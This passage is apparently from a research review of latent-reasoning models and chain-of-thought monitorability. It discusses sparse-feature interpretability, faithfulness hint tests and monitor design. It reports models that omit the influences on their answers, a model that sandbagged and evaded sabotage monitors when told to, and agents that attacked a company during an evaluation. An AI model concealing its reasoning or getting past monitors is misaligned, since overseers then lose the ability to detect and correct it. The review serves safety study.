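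### Features fitted after training

Fitting an autoencoder to a finished model does not reduce the model's accuracy when researchers use the autoencoder only for inspection. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit one to whole steps of written reasoning. An encoder takes the earlier steps and the current one and produces a sparse vector. A decoder then has to reconstruct the current step from the earlier steps and this vector. Because the decoder already has the earlier steps, the vector only needs to hold what the current step adds.

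To check this, Yang and colleagues decoded sparse vectors alongside the earlier steps of a different solution. The outputs contained almost no content from the original context, as judged by language models. With a Llama-based encoder, a classifier also predicted from the vector whether a GSM8K step was correct with 81% accuracy, compared with 70% for always guessing the more common answer.

The encoder is a separately trained network that reads the finished step, so this result doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' inference that models partly know whether a step is correct while they write it. The features are also less sparse than the name suggests. On average, about 16% of the Llama version's 2,048 components are active, or roughly 320, which is more than twice LSTR's budget. Swapping components between two steps changed the order of operations in the rewritten text, but this tested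 the autoencoder's decoder, not the model that had originally solved the problem.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, intervened on the original model. They looked for autoencoder features whose activation rose or fell when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, then increased the activation of a selected feature at the first generated token only. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% with a direct prompt to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it scored when asked to reason. Suppressing such features lowered accuracy even when the prompt asked for reasoning.

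This is stronger causal evidence than the other designs offer, but it supports a simpler claim. The average response grew from 17 to 83 tokens, so the feature seems to make the model write out its steps. It replaces the instruction to reason, not the written reasoning, and it doesn't show what the model computes at any step. He and colleagues found no gain on GPQA's science questions, although asking for written reasoning lowered accuracy there too.

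*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2026) adds software that uses a model's features to detect active concepts, turns these concepts into propositions, and applies logical rules to draw conclusions that can steer the model. A person can check every rule, but the resulting chain shows how the added software reached its conclusions, and the model may have reached its own answer in another way.

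A further design could be especially useful for latent reasoning. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes transcoders that learn only what training changed in each MLP:

MLP_base(*x*) + *T*(*x*) ≈ MLP_trained(*x*)

Here *T* is the transcoder. If the base model is the original Llama and the trained model is CODI, the features would describe what CODI's training added to the backbone's MLPs, where much of the arithmetic may take place. LSTR's transcoder sits after those layers, so it can't show what happens in them. The adapters would still miss changes to attention, because the method copies attention from the trained model.

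### The missing comparison

Wang and colleagues compare LSTR with dense methods, but not with a transcoder fitted to a dense latent reasoner after training, so it is hard to tell what building sparsity into the model achieves. CoLaR is the natural model to test because it is trained on the same targets and is about as accurate as LSTR at *r* = 2.

Researchers would first train CoLaR as usual and record its hidden states and the mean vectors that its latent head predicts from them. With CoLaR frozen, they would train a skip transcoder to make the same predictions, with 32,768 features and a limit of 128, as in LSTR. They would then replace the latent head with the transcoder, measure accuracy, and repeat the feature-removal experiments. They should also fit a linear map without any features, since LSTR's skip path alone preserves most of its accuracy. If the linear map reproduces the latent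 head's predictions almost perfectly, the features can add little to them.

If the fitted transcoder kept CoLaR's accuracy and its features were as easy to understand and control as LSTR's, there would be little reason to train with the sparsity limit. Researchers could inspect any suitable latent model this way, including more accurate ones such as CODI, which has a small network between steps that a transcoder could also imitate. They could also refit the transcoder with smaller values of *k* without retraining the model. Coconut would need a different approach because it feeds its hidden states back unchanged, so there is no computation between steps for a transcoder to imitate.

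LSTR likely has one advantage because its backbone adapts to the transcoder during training, so the hidden states can become easier to express with a few features. A transcoder fitted afterwards has to work with whatever hidden states CoLaR produces. Each predicted vector becomes part of the next input, so the transcoder's errors may build up, and a small error at one step could make the answer wrong after 13 steps. Training the transcoder on trajectories it has helped produce might reduce this problem, and would make the test fairer to the after-the-fact approach.

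The table compares LSTR with the main alternatives. The accuracy column gives each method's difference from written reasoning on GSM8K, in percentage points. The methods use different backbones and training setups, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Design | Readable unit | Built in or fitted afterwards | Accuracy difference | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTR | sparse features | built in | −9.2 (Llama 1B) | removing features lowers accuracy, with weak controls |
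| LOTUS | one token per position | built in | −1.5 (Llama 3B) | indirect: matching tokens improves training |
| SIM-CoT with CODI | one written step per vector | vectors built in, decoder separate | −9.2 (Llama 3B) | indirect: matching steps improves training |
| PMPS | tokens nearest to each vector | vectors built in, reading separate | −7.8 (Llama 3B) | indirect: matching the solution improves training |
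| DLR | new tokens and their translation | tokens built in, decoder separate | −20.9 (Qwen3-4B) | indirect: rewarding useful translations improves training |
| CoCoMix | features of an existing autoencoder | built in | doesn't replace written reasoning | changing concepts steers the text |
| Step-level autoencoder | features of a written step | fitted afterwards | none, model unchanged | edits change the autoencoder's output only |
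| Feature steering | one autoencoder feature | fitted afterwards | −6.0 (Llama 8B), still writes steps | raising or suppressing the feature changes accuracy |

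## What is lost and gained when there is no written reasoning to read?

Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. The loss from replacing it depends on how much it reveals, and on whether hidden vectors or sparse features could reveal the same things.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain-of-thought should mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert changed models' choices without appearing in their written reasoning.

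Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user and one placed in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*.

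Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the runs that contained one, or about 29%. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

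These rates also depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people, some methods agreed with each other hardly more often than chance. Part of the spread between 25% and 89.9% may therefore come from differences in scoring.

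A keyword search found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer misses most of the evidence.

Training can make models much less likely to acknowledge using hints. When Chen, Benton and colleagues used reinforcement learning in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward, the models exploited hints more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

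Hint tests only detect omissions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two further problems. A model may need the extra computation that comes with writing tokens, while the words describe something unrelated to that computation. Researchers can test for this by altering steps and checking whether the answer changes as expected. A model may also hide information in its choice of words, which researchers can test for by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether accuracy falls.

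Researchers can also use sparse features to study written reasoning. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) used autoencoders on two Pythia models that solved grade-school problems with and without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. They copied a small set of features from the step-by-step run into the plain run. This made the correct answer more likely in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter one. The useful information was spread across many features. So in the larger model, the prompt for written reasoning changes internal states that affect the answer, but the written steps could still describe those states inaccurately.

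### How incomplete text can still catch misbehaviour

A monitor, which may be a person or another AI system, doesn't need a full account of the model's computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* gives the example of a model that plans to trick a user into granting it full control of a computer. If the model needs to reason to carry out the plan, monitoring requires the incriminating part of that reasoning to be readable, but the rest of the text can describe the computation poorly. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also doesn't require the written reasoning to be completely faithful.

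Even a low rate of acknowledgement can expose repeated misbehaviour. If a model mentions a leaked answer key in 25% of the problems where it uses one, independently each time, a monitor has a 94% chance of seeing at least one mention in ten such problems (1 − 0.75¹⁰). At a rate of 2%, the chance is only 18%. Repetition is little help to a monitor when the misbehaviour is a single serious act, or when the model hides its reasoning systematically.

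Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why incriminating reasoning might appear in text. Models often think aloud even when they don't have to, and some tasks are too hard for them to do without writing out their reasoning. Training or awareness of a monitor could remove the habit of thinking aloud. The need to write is more dependable because it follows from the architecture, but it protects only against harms that require long reasoning, and a model might still write harmless-looking text that carries a hidden meaning.

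OpenAI researchers built 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. According to a summary by the agency Winsome Marketing, monitors that read the model's written reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning generally helped.

There is also a real case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's view that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. That is the company's own judgement after the event. But investigators did rely on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened, as Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

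### Written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

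Astra also has much more control over its written reasoning. In more than 13,000 tasks, OpenAI instructed models to change their own reasoning text. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings. Merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a system card passage in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

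OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model is told to evade. But monitorability also fell in its standard evaluations, according to the system card passages in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that monitors with full context did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

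OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the system that raised the flags reads the model's reasoning, some of that improvement could come from Astra's written reasoning revealing less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure of how often a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or monitored. A model that had such thoughts without writing them down would score well on it.

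Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models but still finds its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its written reasoning than an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving. The companies use different tests, so readers can't use these reports to rank their models.

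### Has a leading developer adopted latent reasoning?

Davies and Bearman, who reviewed disclosures up to mid-October 2026, write that no frontier model has been confirmed to use latent reasoning. The closest case is again Astra, because the technology publication *The Information* reported that part of it uses recurrent depth, which means looping through the same layers. Kahn treats the report as fact, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed it.

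Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", as Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. If his figure is right, Astra can do at most about twice as much serial computation as GPT-4 between written tokens. By comparison, an average LSTR trajectory at *r* = 2 makes 13 passes through its much smaller backbone between the question and the answer, without producing a readable token.

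Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. This is plausible because a more capable model can do more in each pass and needs to write less. OpenAI's published results don't separate that effect from any effect of recurrence.

Many critics worry less about Astra than about the precedent. Kahn describes their fear that other companies will copy the technique and extend it until models no longer need readable reasoning. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* relays a claim from *The Information* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar approaches. It also reports OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't plan to move completely to opaque reasoning, though this doesn't rule out a partial move. OpenAI calls preserving chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of its research, but that doesn't commit the company to a particular architecture.

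### What the disagreement is about

Korbak and colleagues, who include Pachocki and researchers from several competing companies, want developers to measure monitorability and consider it when they train and release models. They don't call for a ban on latent reasoning, but they write that a developer who goes ahead with an architecture that has no readable reasoning should explain the decision in the model's documentation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, takes a stricter view. He wrote on X that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

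The case for latent reasoning is that it could be faster and more capable than written reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite theoretical work in which latent models can solve some problems, such as graph search, more effectively than models that write out their reasoning, but they find little sign that current latent models have realised this advantage. For now, there is better evidence that latent reasoning is faster, though small latent models are usually less accurate at arithmetic than models that write.

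Dilgren and Wiegreffe also question how much transparency current latent models give up, since vocabulary projection recovers much of their arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues object that similar patterns appear in models without the latent loop, so readable vectors don't establish how a model reached its answer. Success with arithmetic also doesn't show that projection would help a monitor detect an intention to deceive a user. An investigator can search for the number 600 because the calculation requires it, but an intention to deceive has no single token to search for.

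The main safety question is whether latent reasoning removes the need to write. Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard tasks a transformer must use its written text as working memory, and that people can usually understand the text because the model learned language from people. LSTR has a similar constraint, since a long calculation has to return to the early layers through the latent vectors. But LSTR's features, unlike words, don't have meanings that people already know from years of shared language.

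### Three kinds of record

The table compares written reasoning, dense latent reasoning and LSTR as records of how a model reached its answer.

| | Written | Dense latent | Sparse latent (LSTR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is its meaning apparent? | usually, though the language can drift | no, but projection recovers many arithmetic results | no, labels offer only a first guess |
| Does it cause the answer? | often, but perhaps not through what the words mean | depends on the model and task | removing top features lowers accuracy, by an uncertain mechanism |
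| Is it complete? | no, models omit influences and compute between tokens | no, the backbone also stores information elsewhere | no, the skip path and backbone carry information too |
| Can training distort it? | yes | yes | probably, but so far untested |

Anyone can understand a written step such as "600 × 0.4 = 240", but the model might already have computed the answer before writing it. LSTR's sparse features are harder to interpret. An experimenter can switch one off and measure the effect, but may not know what the feature represents. Wang and colleagues call the meaning of the features an open question, which their method lets researchers study but does not resolve.

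Written reasoning often has a large causal effect on the answer. When Zhang et al. and Chang et al. swapped it between problems, most answers changed. It is unclear whether the words affect the answer through their ordinary meaning and whether they leave out other influences. LSTR's causal evidence is also limited, because removing features disrupts the latent vector as well as deleting what they contributed.

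Written tokens, latent vectors and active features all give an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. Software can save every one that returns to the bottom layer, but the layers in between do most of the computing, and the record doesn't show how. LSTR's features also cover only one part of the vector.

Training can distort written reasoning in several ways. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding only correct answers may let the language drift away from readable English. Rewarding reasoning that looks good can teach a model to write something other than what it relies on. Even if a monitor is never used to train the model directly, developers who use it to find and fix tasks that models cheat on may keep the training runs where it missed the cheating.

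Hidden states can drift too, as they did when Deng and colleagues trained their system only on correct answers. Wang and colleagues haven't put LSTR under this pressure, because they train it only to imitate compressed written solutions, without reinforcement learning. That training also ties its features to familiar symbols. If developers later rewarded only correct answers, the features would keep the same numbers but change in meaning. Readers can often see when text turns into gibberish, but they couldn't tell an outdated feature label from a valid one by looking at it.

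### When a model copies a leaked answer

A version of the hint test shows how these weaknesses would matter in practice. Suppose the problem about Tom's games comes with a note that gives the answer as 300. The model answers 300, but the correct answer is 240.

A model that writes out its reasoning might mention the note, and a monitor would easily catch that. It might instead invent a calculation, such as 200 × 3 = 600 and 600 × 0.5 = 300. This hides the note's influence, but a reader can see that 0.5 doesn't match the 40% in the question. The influence is harder to detect when the note gives the correct answer, because the model could copy 240 and write a flawless solution that looks the same as honest work.

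With a dense latent model, vocabulary projection might show "300" at the first latent step, before "600" appears. This would be suspicious, but the vector might contain the number only because it was in the prompt. To test this, an investigator could replace the latent vectors with those from a run without the note. If the answer returned to 240, the original vectors probably carried the copied number. If it stayed at 300, the model may have taken the number directly from the note when it wrote its answer.

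With LSTR, a feature labelled "300" might be highly active at the first step. If switching it off changed the answer to 240, that would be good evidence that the feature carried the copied number. But the same feature could be active when the model calculates 300 itself. LSTR's training also does little to encourage a separate feature for copying, because the targets are tokens from arithmetic solutions, which never mention an answer key. The investigator could compare many problems with and without such notes and look for features that respond to them, but the skip path might still carry the number, bypassing those features.

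Comparing each model's behavior with and without the note would reveal the note's influence, whatever record the model kept. Outside an experiment, however, nobody knows which sentence of a long prompt to remove. Written reasoning can sometimes identify an influence that no one had thought to test for, which undescribed features can't do. The features are more useful once an investigator suspects an influence, because they offer specific places to intervene.

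### What a monitor of sparse features would need

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring written reasoning. The text must exist and be necessary for the model's complex reasoning; people must be able to read it; it must reflect the computation; the monitor must catch harmful behaviour; and monitoring the text must work better than monitoring actions alone. All five have counterparts for sparse features.

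The model would have to depend on its features for the reasoning that matters. This favours training without a skip path, and it requires testing how much information bypasses the features through the backbone. The features would also need descriptions that predict when they activate on new problems and what changing them does. Those descriptions would need rechecking after every round of training.

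The monitor would need examples of misbehaviour to learn from, and different kinds of misbehaviour to be tested on. It could work without descriptions of the features, for instance as a classifier that learns which feature patterns come before a copied answer. But a classifier trained on copied answers might miss sabotage, and people would find it hard to check why it raised an alarm.

False alarms also matter. If one trajectory in 1,000 involves misbehaviour and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about ten false alarms for each real case. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when rerunning the model to get a new response takes few resources.

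Sparse features would also have to beat simpler methods. OpenAI is looking into monitors based on a model's ordinary internal activations, according to Financial Express. Two obvious baselines would be a classifier on LSTR's dense hidden states and the rough transcript from its output layer. If either detected copied answers just as well, the features would be useful mainly for explaining and testing an alarm.

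Outside checks would become harder to arrange. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified third parties access to raw written reasoning, which they can read immediately. To check a feature monitor, an outside evaluator would need the feature activations, their descriptions and a way to intervene on the model, all of which reveal more about how the developer built the model.

Wang and colleagues haven't tested such a monitor on LSTR. Their one experiment outside mathematics uses StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. LSTR scored 61.1%, compared with 58.5% for CoLaR, 64.8% for written reasoning, and about 50% for guessing. These questions give a model no incentive to misbehave. As a small first test, researchers could add leaked answers to half of LSTR's arithmetic problems, train a monitor on LSTR's features, and then try it on problems with leaks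 in places it had never seen.
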